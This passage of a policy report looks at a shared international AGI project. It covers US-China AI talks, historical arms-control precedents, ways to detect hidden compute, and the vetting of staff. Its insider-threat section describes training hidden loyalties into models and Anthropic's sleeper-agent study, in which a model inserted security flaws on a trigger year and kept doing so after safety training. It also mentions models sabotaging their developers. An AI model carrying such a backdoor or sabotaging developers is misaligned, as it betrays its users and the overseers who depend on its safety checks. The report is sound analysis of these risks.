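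The Shenzhen understanding is even less definite. According to VOA, it appears in no written statement from the talks. China's account mentions human control of AI in general, but not military decisions specifically. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would be much broader if Bessent described it accurately, but "major military actions" is vague, and neither government has proposed a way to verify compliance.

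In September, just after the Washington summit, Trump said he didn't want to "integrate" with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." On 16 November, three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen, his Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the meeting went ahead. Trump then said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He also said "whoever wins SI wins".

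These contacts weaken the claim that exclusion rules out all cooperation, since the two governments agreed to talk about accidents while competing hard over chips. But they aren't evidence that either would accept a joint project. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown or a grand agreement might be the wrong approach with China. She suggested starting smaller, for example by sharing good practice in cybersecurity and preventing terrorists from misusing AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

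### Intelsat and Intersputnik

MacAskill based his draft on Intelsat, a consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. In 1971 the Soviet Union and eight other communist states signed an agreement to create a rival consortium of their own, Intersputnik.

The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat, which was open to any member of the International Telecommunication Union. But Intelsat based votes on how much each country used the system, and Soviet citizens made few international calls, so Moscow would have had a very small share of the votes in an organisation that an American company managed. Moscow's separate organisation, Intersputnik, gave every member one vote. The terms of membership may therefore explain why Moscow wanted a separate organisation. They don't explain why it had satellites, because it launched its first successful Molniya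 communications satellite in April 1965, the same month that Intelsat launched its first satellite.

The same could happen with AGI if the founders invited China to join on terms that left it powerless. Beijing might see such an invitation as little different from exclusion and reject it, as Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

The split didn't last. China joined Intelsat in 1977 and never joined Intersputnik, and the Soviet Union joined Intelsat in 1991, shortly before it collapsed. Intersputnik added members such as Vietnam, Laos and Afghanistan and still exists, but Intelsat became far larger. The two systems also worked together on the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which from 1978 ran over one Intelsat circuit and one Molniya circuit so that neither side depended entirely on the other's satellites.

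Intelsat is a weaker precedent than it looks for founders who would rather start without China and admit it later. Its lead never threatened the Soviet Union's survival, so Moscow could wait 27 years. A government that believed the first AGI would determine who ruled the world could not wait that long. Intelsat's founders also lost little by being relaxed about the rivalry between satellite networks, because it was almost harmless (*H* in the formula was close to zero).

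### China's space station

The International Space Station looks like a stronger case for the claim that exclusion creates rivals. In April 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from using its funds to cooperate directly with China without special clearance. China launched its first small space laboratory that September. In 2021 it began assembling a permanent station, Tiangong, and had all three main modules in orbit by the end of 2022.

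The Wolf Amendment can't have caused China's decision to build a space station, however, because the decision came first. China's leaders approved a crewed space programme in 1992 with a station as its third stage, and the government gave the station itself final approval in 2010.

Earlier exclusion is a more plausible cause. In 2007 a Chinese vice-minister said that China hoped to join the International Space Station, but the American government didn't want China to take part. If the United States had agreed, China might have built a smaller station or built one later. But China's plan for a station was already 15 years old, and it wanted the prestige and experience of building its own. Exclusion probably made the Chinese station more urgent and certainly removed one reason to give it up.

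Russia's experience with space stations suggests that admitting a state to a joint project can keep it from building a rival, at least for a time. In the early 1990s Russia was planning a new station, Mir-2. The United States invited it into the international space station project in 1993 and paid it hundreds of millions of dollars. The core module that Russia had been building for Mir-2 became part of the joint station. Russia has since announced plans for a separate station, so membership delayed a rival by about three decades but didn't permanently end Russia's ambition to build one.

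Russia accepted largely because it was nearly broke and couldn't easily have paid for Mir-2 alone. In 2010 China had a growing economy and could do without the Americans. Which case AGI resembles depends on computing power. If Chinese chips are many years behind, China might need the founders' chips as badly as Russia needed money, and membership could persuade it to give up a separate programme. If China is only six months behind and can build enough data centres with its own chips, it has much less reason to stop.

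The Soviet Union and China both already had programmes, so neither precedent shows that exclusion creates a rival from nothing. Exclusion, or poor terms, seems to have removed an opportunity to merge those programmes with somebody else's.

### The security dilemma

The more general argument against exclusion is the security dilemma. A state that builds up its strength to protect itself makes its neighbours feel less safe, so they build up too, and everyone ends up in more danger even if nobody wanted to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when others can't tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one.

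The first state to have AGI might be able to disarm the others, and the same model could be used to design a vaccine or plan an invasion. China couldn't verify by inspection that an American-led project was only for defence. The project's founders could promise restraint, but China would have to trust governments that had just refused to let it in.

Supporters of exclusion openly seek a lead over authoritarian states. In September Amodei wrote that democracies should stay as far ahead of autocracies as they can, because a big lead would give them the "breathing room" to slow down. China's Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupted global AI governance. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees calls to slow AI down as an American attempt to assert dominance. A pause that followed a large American lead could look to Beijing like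 a way of making that lead permanent.

Amodei replies that a leader can stop and test only if it is far enough ahead. Suppose that making AGI safe takes an extra 12 months. A project with an 18-month lead could do all of that work and still be six months ahead if its rival continued at the same speed. A project with a six-month lead would have to skip half the safety work or fall behind.

But the size of the lead depends on what the rival does. If China responded to exclusion by working a third faster, it would make 16 months of progress in those 12 months, and the lead would shrink to two months. If chip controls held China to half speed, the lead would still be 12 months at the end. The reply is therefore good if chip controls work and China can't make up for them with money, theft or cleverer methods, but bad if exclusion gives China's leaders a reason to spend whatever it takes.

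The leader also has to use its extra time for safety. Trump said in September that the United States was at least a year ahead, and in the same conversation that it was "not going to be putting on brakes". He seems to value the lead for its own sake. Bessent argued that American laboratories must stay at the frontier because that is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that thinks this way would be reluctant to give up any of its lead for safety, however long the lead was. Amodei would use the lead for safety, but he doesn't run the government. The members of a joint project might also disagree about when to stop.

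Matt Sheehan, also of the Carnegie Endowment, describes a third possibility between racing and agreeing, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI out of self-interest, whatever the other did. This makes sense for risks that fall mainly on the country that takes them, such as a model that sabotages its own developers. It works less well when one country benefits from cutting corners but everyone shares the danger. The trade specialist Alex Capri, whom CBS News also quotes, calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries would be safer with restraint but each speeds up for fear of the other.

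The security dilemma also applies only if neither side wants to dominate the other. If one does, its rival's fears are correct and reassurance would be a mistake. Knowing whether a state is an autocracy isn't enough to tell whether it wants to dominate others, since a government can repress its own people and leave its neighbours alone, and democracies have started wars. Founders who exclude autocracies for their own security, and not because of how those governments treat their citizens, should ask which states are aggressive.

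### Whether two blocs would be safer than one project

Some people might welcome a rival bloc, because a joint project that included every great power would have no strong outsiders to restrain it. Two blocs, each with its own AGI, could restrain each other as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Neither bloc's leader could rule the world, and a mistake in one model specification wouldn't affect everyone.

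This requires the two blocs to stay roughly equal, which may be difficult in an intelligence explosion. If capabilities doubled every four months, a bloc with a six-month lead would have systems about 2.8 times as capable as its rival's. If they doubled every month, its systems would be 64 times as capable. A lead that hardly matters in 2026 could therefore be decisive once AI is doing the research.

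MacAskill and Hadshar's model, which uses a 20% chance that a democracy's leader has authoritarian impulses, gives a rough comparison. This report also assumes that China's leader certainly has them, that there is a 50% chance that one bloc pulls decisively ahead, and that the American bloc wins in three out of four such cases.

- With two blocs, the winner is a would-be autocrat 40% of the time (0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 100%). The chance that one rules the world is half of that, or 20%.
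- In a shared project where Washington and Beijing each have a veto, the chance is 4% if two would-be autocrats would agree to share power 20% of the time.

With these invented numbers, two blocs disperse power better only if the chance of a decisive lead is below 10%. The comparison favours the shared project by assuming that China would stop its own programme if it joined. If two would-be autocrats were certain to reach a deal, the shared project would be as dangerous as the two blocs. The comparison also leaves out the harm that a race or war between the blocs could do even if neither won.

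A two-year lead might give democracies enough time to make AGI safe, but it would also prevent the excluded bloc from acting as a check on them. A short lead would preserve that check but leave too little time for safety. People who favour exclusion because it gives democracies a commanding position therefore can't also count on the excluded bloc to restrain them.

Even a stable balance would protect some people much better than others. It might stop Washington or Beijing from ruling the whole world, but people in China would still live under a government whose AGI obeyed it, and so might many people in countries that depended on China. Small states would gain something because the blocs would have to compete for them. Kazakhstan can deal with both now, but if Washington sends its letter and means it, countries like Kazakhstan will have to give up one of their two offers.

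## Whether promises by closed societies can be checked

A government that joined a shared AGI project would have to promise not to build AGI on its own. If it could secretly break that promise, its membership would do little to prevent a dangerous rival project. People who would accept the promise from a democracy but not from an autocracy often assume that a democracy would get caught breaking it.

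### Secrets in open and closed societies

A covert AI programme needs money, buildings, electricity and staff. In a democracy, legislators can ask where the money went, reporters can visit the buildings, courts can order a company to hand over documents, and an engineer who objects can talk to any of them. An engineer in a closed society has fewer people to tell and takes a much greater personal risk by telling them.

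Suppose a covert programme employs 500 people. If each has a 1% chance of exposing it in any year, the programme's chance of exposure within a year is over 99%. If each has a 0.05% chance, the programme's chance of exposure falls to 22%. These numbers are invented, and they assume that people decide independently.

Closed states object that equal inspections reveal more about them than about open states. Suppose Beijing can already locate 80% of American data centres from newspapers, planning records and company accounts, while Washington can locate only 40% of China's. Inspecting every site would then show Washington the other 60% of China's data centres, but show Beijing only the other 20% of America's. An American could reply that China's secrecy was an unfair advantage to begin with. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that during the Cold War the United States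 favoured inspections because it thought its openness put it at a disadvantage, while the Soviet Union resisted them.

### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons, because states could remove that fear by allowing enough inspections. But inspectors who can tell whether a state is arming usually learn other things too, such as where its forces are weak. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that is thorough enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the other side would gain more by attacking, or by using what it had learned in an arms race, than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

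In a simplified form of their model, a state has no reason to cheat if

*q* × *G* ≤ (1 − *q*) × *t* × *L* + *c*

Here *q* is the chance that a covert programme succeeds before the next check, *G* is what the state would gain from success, *t* is the chance that the check exposes an unfinished programme, *L* is what the state would lose if caught, and *c* is the programme's cost. Suppose *G* is 40, *L* is 10 and *c* is 1. To deter cheating, each check has to expose a third of unfinished programmes if *q* is 10%, and about 88% if *q* is 20%. AGI is a hard case because *G* could be enormous and knowledge taken from the joint project would increase *q*.

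Iraq shows how badly the second condition can fail. After the Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He had no such weapons and had suspended the programmes by 1996, though he planned to restart them once sanctions ended. But the United States was also trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and question the office that had concealed the old programmes and also ran his personal security. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at these sites, and senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons.

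A refusal to allow inspections is weak evidence of cheating when the government has another reason to fear them. If China let inspectors into commercial data centres but not military ones, it might be hiding an AGI programme or just its military plans.

Democracies have resisted inspections too. Between the world wars, Britain opposed checks on land and air forces because inspectors would have seen how few supplies it had, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count.

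Much of this evidence comes from what officials said, and a government that meant to cheat would also claim that inspections threatened its security. Iraq is a stronger case because investigators later searched the country and obtained recordings of Saddam's meetings.

### What changes inside a joint project

In the project's own data centres, the trade-off would be much milder. Members with engineers there would see the training runs and share many of the methods, so checking on one another would reveal little they didn't already know.

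The harder problem is that a state could run a covert parallel programme at home, using what its returning engineers remember. Chips are harder to take home than knowledge. In a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the plan's authors points out that algorithms spread to covert projects but computing power doesn't. This is a good reason to look for hidden chips rather than hidden ideas.

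A joint project could also make cheating easier to recognise. If the project alone may train very large models, any national training run of that size is a violation, and inspectors don't have to work out what it is for.

### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan of 1946 was based on the same idea. Advisers to the American government had concluded that inspections alone couldn't keep atomic energy peaceful, because countries could use the same materials for power stations and bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own or manage dangerous operations, including uranium mines, so any secret national plant would break the rules whatever its purpose.

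Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added that punishment for violators should be certain and that no country should be able to veto it. The Soviet Union made a counterproposal five days later, and the two sides never resolved their differences.

| Issue | American position | Soviet position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | The authority would run dangerous plants and search for hidden ones | International ownership would violate sovereignty; in 1947 Moscow offered periodic inspections instead |
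| Sequence | Controls come first, and the United States gives up its bombs in stages | A ban comes first, and states destroy their bombs within three months |
| Veto | No state can veto the punishment of a violation | The permanent members of the Security Council keep their veto |

At the end of 1946, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because it couldn't work without the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

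Each side's preferred sequence would have put the other at risk. If the Soviet Union had admitted inspectors first, they could have revealed targets to the only country with atomic bombs. If the United States had disarmed first, it would have given up its advantage in return for a promise it couldn't yet check. But Stalin already had a bomb programme and badly wanted it to succeed, so better terms might not have persuaded him to agree.

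An AGI treaty would face the same disputes as the Baruch Plan. China might refuse to close its national programme until the joint one was running, and the founders might refuse to share anything until China had closed it. Both could take small steps at the same time, so that neither had to trust the other with much at once. The parties would also need to agree in advance on who could veto enforcement. MacAskill's draft lets the United States block it, the kind of veto Baruch wanted to take away from the great powers.

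### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no routine inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped to write the convention, signed it, and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people.

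In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Nobody outside the country could settle the question, because the government controlled the hospital records, the press and access to the city. In the 1990s a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

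The best information about the Soviet biological weapons programme came from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991, but their hosts still denied that the work was for weapons. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme the following year, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

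Covert AI work, like a covert biological weapons programme, would be hard to tell from civilian work, because a data centre that trains medical models looks much like one that trains a forbidden AGI. But the AI work would need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, while biological weapons scientists could grow their most important material in a tank.

### Inspectors at a Soviet missile factory

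In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites couldn't track these missiles reliably because they were small and moved on mobile launchers, so the treaty needed inspectors.

In the first talks, between 1980 and 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into their most sensitive factories.

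According to Coe and Vaynman, the talks succeeded once negotiators asked for less. They agreed to continuously monitor one missile factory on each side, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and the inspections continued for another ten years.

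The Soviet Union was still a one-party state when it signed, so a closed society can accept intrusive checks. But Mikhail Gorbachev was already making it more open, which probably helped. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, summarised by New Books Network (2026), argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible. Founders might therefore get Beijing to accept more checks during a change of leadership than in a settled period.

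The treaty eventually failed. HCSS (2024), a research centre in The Hague, records that years after the inspections had ended, Washington accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and that Washington withdrew from the treaty in 2019. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Washington usually avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiations. Finding a covert AGI programme would achieve little if the other members preferred not to mention it.

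### How inspectors could look for hidden AI

Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to put every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

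This verification would be strict, but much of it relies on governments declaring what they have. The draft also lets a country request a challenge inspection if it suspects that another has undeclared sites. The United States and China would both have to approve these inspections, so the final treaty would have to make clear that neither can veto an inspection of itself.

The methods differ in how much they depend on the politics of the country they are used in:

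| Method | Does it need the government's permission? | Does it depend on political openness? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking new chips | Only for chips made or used there | Partly, because honest company records help |
| Inspecting data centres | Yes | Little, if inspectors can go where they need to |
| Satellite images | No | No |
| Electricity records | Usually | Partly, because a state utility could falsify them |
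| Interviews with researchers | Usually | Heavily |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Heavily |
| Spies and intercepted messages | No | Partly, because closed states are harder to spy on |

Tracking new chips is the most promising of these, because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, one Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and only three companies make the necessary memory. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible yet. But China is trying to make its own chips, and the more it succeeds, the more this method will rely on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

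Chips that already exist are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. Buyers can also lie. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips, despite American export controls.

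The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten reports its estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. Comments under *Additional research for Plan A* quote the post's estimate that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. The median is still equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that someone later finds them. The post acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects.

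Satellite searches for data centres rely mainly on spotting cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which look odd on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10-megawatt detection limit on a single analysis, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding small sites.

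The next table combines their findings with the time a hidden site would need to reach two proposed limits on training if its chips ran at 40% of maximum speed.

| Size of hidden site, in H100s | Can satellites find it, if nobody disguises it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations (Scher and colleagues' limit) | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations (MacAskill's limit) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 10 months |
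| 10,000 | Usually | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | No | 10 months | 800 years |

MacAskill's limit would be much easier to enforce, because only a very large site could break it in a reasonable time. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hid its facilities, nobody could rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger one would be hard to hide.

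Knowledge from the joint project could allow a covert programme to use a smaller site. If it cut the computation needed to a tenth, 10,000 H100s could do in 10 months what would otherwise take 100,000. Ordinary progress in algorithms, at the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, would have nearly the same effect in two years. The founders would then have to lower the limit and look for smaller sites.

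Hiding the electricity that AI chips use may also become easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce. It also reports that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for five years, the same computing power would need only about 12 megawatts, close to the limit of what satellites can reliably detect.

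A state could also divide the work among many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that this would make hidden clusters harder to find, though whistleblowers could still expose the programme. But whistleblowing, one of the best methods for detecting a dispersed programme, works badly in a closed society.

Interviews might partly make up for a closed society's secrecy. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, so inspectors could ask many of them what they are working on. But a researcher has good reason to lie if his family lives under the government he would be accusing. In 2002 the Security Council authorised inspectors to take Iraqi scientists and their families abroad for interviews. An AGI treaty could include the same right, though the researchers would still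 have to be willing to leave.

Governments would also use spies. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will fill the world with disinformation and make human sources more important. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where spies will operate. A closed state with good surveillance might therefore become harder to spy on just when other countries most needed to know what it was doing.

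The best combination for a joint project would probably be chip tracking, satellites and challenge inspections, since none of them depends on a free press. Inspectors would still have to see inside suspicious buildings. The treaty could make these inspections safer for the government by keeping AI chips away from military computers, as Scher and colleagues suggest, and by using checks that confirm what a chip has been doing without revealing the model or its data. Researchers have proposed such checks, which would serve much the same purpose as the INF sensor, but haven't finished developing them.

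### Whether democracies would get caught

Democracies can also keep large programmes secret. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, and the public and most of Congress knew nothing of it for about three years. Truman learned the details only after he became president. Soviet spies knew about the project long before then, so it was better hidden from the American public than from the Soviet government.

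Wartime censorship helped democracies keep secrets, but they have kept them in peacetime too. In 1970 President Nixon ordered America's stocks of toxin weapons destroyed. The CIA kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin anyway, which a Senate committee exposed in 1975. The National Security Agency began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk in 2001. Newspapers reported part of the programme in 2006, and Edward Snowden leaked documents confirming it in 2013.

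Openness worked in these cases, but it took years. That may be soon enough to stop a slow military build-up, though it would be too late if a covert programme could reach AGI in 18 months.

Private companies add to the secrecy because they don't have to release their strongest models and can use them internally for research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing such internal use, suggests that companies could tell the government about these systems in return for energy and better security. This would inform the American government, but the Chinese government would learn nothing unless the treaty required the information to be shared. If the American government wanted to cheat, it could hide its programme in a company and call the details trade secrets.

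A rival also has to believe what it sees. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, later said he had been sure that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme like his own. Despite two decades of press freedom and congressional hearings there, he believed this until he visited American sites in December 1991.

AI could further weaken the advantage of openness by replacing employees who might reveal a secret programme. Suppose a covert American programme needed only 50 employees because AI did most of the research, and each employee had a 1% chance of exposing it in a year. The chance of exposure that year would be 39%, compared with over 99% for a programme with 500 employees. The joint project's founders would therefore have reason to inspect American laboratories as thoroughly as Chinese ones. The American government might object, as Britain did in the 1930s, that inspectors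 would learn too much about its weaknesses.

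## Vetting staff from rival authoritarian states

If China belonged to a joint project, Chinese engineers would probably work on it. They could warn Beijing if another member tried to take over the project, but some might also work for Chinese intelligence. The founders could screen applicants before hiring them, and afterwards limit what each employee can see or change.

### What an insider could do

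| Threat | What the insider needs | Why it is hard to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stealing the model weights | Access to the machines that hold them, and a way to get a huge file out | A single success is permanent |
| Stealing methods | A good memory | Guards can't search what somebody knows |
| Sabotage | Permission to change code, data or safety tests | It can look like an ordinary mistake |
| Training a hidden loyalty into the model | Influence over the training data or the training itself | The model may behave normally until it receives a secret signal |

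The weights are the easiest of the project's secrets to guard because they are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the project let only 10 gigabytes a day leave its network, a thief would need 200 days to send out a copy. Guards would also have to control portable drives, since one can hold two terabytes.

Methods take up much less space. An engineer who remembers which of ten expensive approaches worked could spare a covert parallel programme nine failures.

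Some experimental evidence bears on whether an infiltrator could train a hidden loyalty into a model. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the year in its instructions was 2023, and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. But the researchers controlled the whole training process, which an infiltrator wouldn't, and inserting flaws on a signal is much simpler than secretly serving a foreign government. Planting a hidden loyalty is plausible, but nobody has shown that a lone employee could do it.

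A hidden loyalty could serve any member state. An American engineer, for example, could make the model secretly loyal to the US president, so the defences would have to cover staff from every member state.

### Willing agents and coerced ones

Some agents help the rival state willingly, and others help because they are afraid to refuse. A willing agent may have a political past or unexplained money that investigators can find. But the state may also coerce someone with an honest record years after the project hires him, for example by threatening his parents in Shanghai.

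People who worry about coercion often cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 10 lets intelligence agencies operate abroad, and Article 14 lets them demand help. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Citizens can report officials who exceed their powers, but Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, points out that nothing in the law explicitly lets them refuse a request. The law also doesn't define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to help.

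The legal scholar Jeremy Daum doubts that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law was meant to make citizens gather information. The penalties apply only to obstruction, and the information Article 11 tells the agencies to collect concerns foreign-linked threats to China. But he accepts that people would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the security services.

The wording of China's intelligence law may not matter much. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, concludes that the law covers Chinese citizens abroad but mostly confirms what the state already did, and the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* also describes it as codifying existing practice. Carlsson adds that officials can pressure non-citizens who have relatives or property in China. A treaty clause exempting the project's staff from Article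 7 would therefore give them little protection. The law also isn't evidence that a particular applicant is an agent, since it applies equally to more than a billion people who aren't agents.

The project could do more for people at risk of coercion by offering to move their close relatives abroad, and by promising not to punish anyone who promptly reports a threat. Limits on access would help too, because there is little point in threatening an engineer who can't reach anything valuable. Staff inside China would be harder to protect. The American counterintelligence centre warns that Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals working for American companies in China to assist intelligence efforts (NCSC, 2023). That is a reason not to put sensitive parts of the project in China.

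### Who does the checking

An applicant's home state knows the most about them, since it holds their police files, school records and tax returns. But it may also have sent the applicant as an agent. It could invent a clean past for its agents and reject honest scientists for criticising the government.

The host state, probably the United States, has a capable security service and a strong reason to be careful. If it had the final say, however, it could exclude a rival's best people and cite security as the reason. It might also refuse to explain a rejection, because the explanation could expose its own spies. Investigators employed by the project would be more neutral but would start with no files. The MAGIC proposal doesn't settle which of the three should screen its researchers.

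A reasonable compromise would let any member submit evidence against a candidate and leave the decision to the project's own security office. Members would have to show their evidence to a few cleared officials there. A candidate's home state could propose names, but the office would disregard its approval when deciding.

The security office would have to rely mostly on records from outside the home state. For someone who has spent ten years at universities in Britain and Canada, it could interview colleagues, check finances and confirm that the person did the research they published. For a new graduate who has never left China, it might have only a few papers and an interview. Passing the screen would then be weak evidence that the graduate is safe to hire, though the lack of information isn't itself suspicious.

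Relying on an ally's vetting can fail too. Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British atomic project in 1941, offered his services to Soviet intelligence that year, and became a British citizen in 1942. The German consul in Bristol had reported that he was a communist, but British security officers gave the report little weight because it came from the Nazi government. The United States accepted Britain's clearance, and in 1944 Fuchs reached Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The next year he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed only in 1950, after decoded Soviet messages had led investigators to him.

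A ban on Soviet nationals wouldn't have stopped Fuchs or Theodore Hall, an American-born physicist who also passed secrets from Los Alamos. The consul's report shows how hard it is to use a hostile government's records even when they are correct. If Beijing warned the project that a candidate was politically unreliable, that could mean he was a danger to everyone or only that he supported democracy.

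### What a screen can catch

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people apply and 20 of them are agents. If the screen catches 80% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it flags 16 agents and 49 innocent people, and misses 4 agents. Only about a quarter of the people flagged are agents, even though the screen is right about most applicants. A flag is therefore weak evidence when agents are rare.

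Rejecting everyone flagged turns away about three honest researchers for each agent it keeps out, so it is worthwhile if an agent would do more than three times as much harm as an honest researcher does good. An agent probably would in a job with access to the weights, but might not in a job studying older models.

The project could instead give the 65 a second check and reject only those who failed both. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, the project would reject about 13 agents and only 2 innocent people. But it would admit 7 agents instead of 4.

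Even the stricter policy leaves some danger. If the project randomly hired 200 of the 935 people who passed the first screen, it would have a 62% chance of hiring at least one of the four agents. With 50 hires, the chance would be 20%.

The result also depends on who applies and how well they have prepared:

| Who applies | Agents among 1,000 | People flagged | Share of those flagged who are agents | Agents missed | Share of those cleared who are agents |
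| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone | 20 | 65 | 25% | 4 | 0.4% |
| Anyone, but training halves the agents' chance of being caught | 20 | 57 | 14% | 12 | 1.3% |
| People nominated by a government that makes a quarter of them agents | 250 | 238 | 84% | 50 | 6.6% |

In the last row, a flag is good evidence that someone is an agent, but the people who pass are about 15 times as likely to be agents as those who pass in the first row. If founders let a rival government nominate staff, a better screen therefore could not easily make up for the lost safety.

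A false-alarm rate of 5% may also be too low. In 2003 the US National Research Council worked through a similar example for the polygraph, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. A test sensitive enough to catch 8 of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, a rate of 16%. At that rate, the project's screen would flag 157 innocent applicants instead of 49.

### The cost of suspecting innocent people

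Refusing someone a sensitive job requires much less evidence than prosecuting them. The China Initiative, which the US Justice Department began in November 2018, shows what can happen when a government overlooks this difference. It was meant to counter economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics were about undisclosed Chinese jobs or grants and did not allege that anyone had stolen secrets.

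FBI agents followed Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, for nearly two years before his arrest in 2020. His first trial ended without a verdict, and a judge acquitted him in 2021. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants in the Justice Department's China Initiative by the end of 2021. Nearly 90% were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted about a quarter. The rest weren't necessarily innocent, since some cases were still open and some defendants were abroad. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, partly because it had created a perception of bias.

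Innocent people who were never charged also suffered. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Losing such people would badly hurt an AGI project. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States.

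Vetting can even drive scientists to a rival, along with the expertise it was supposed to protect. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist links. The US government kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led its missile development. Nobody knows whether he would otherwise have stayed in the United States.

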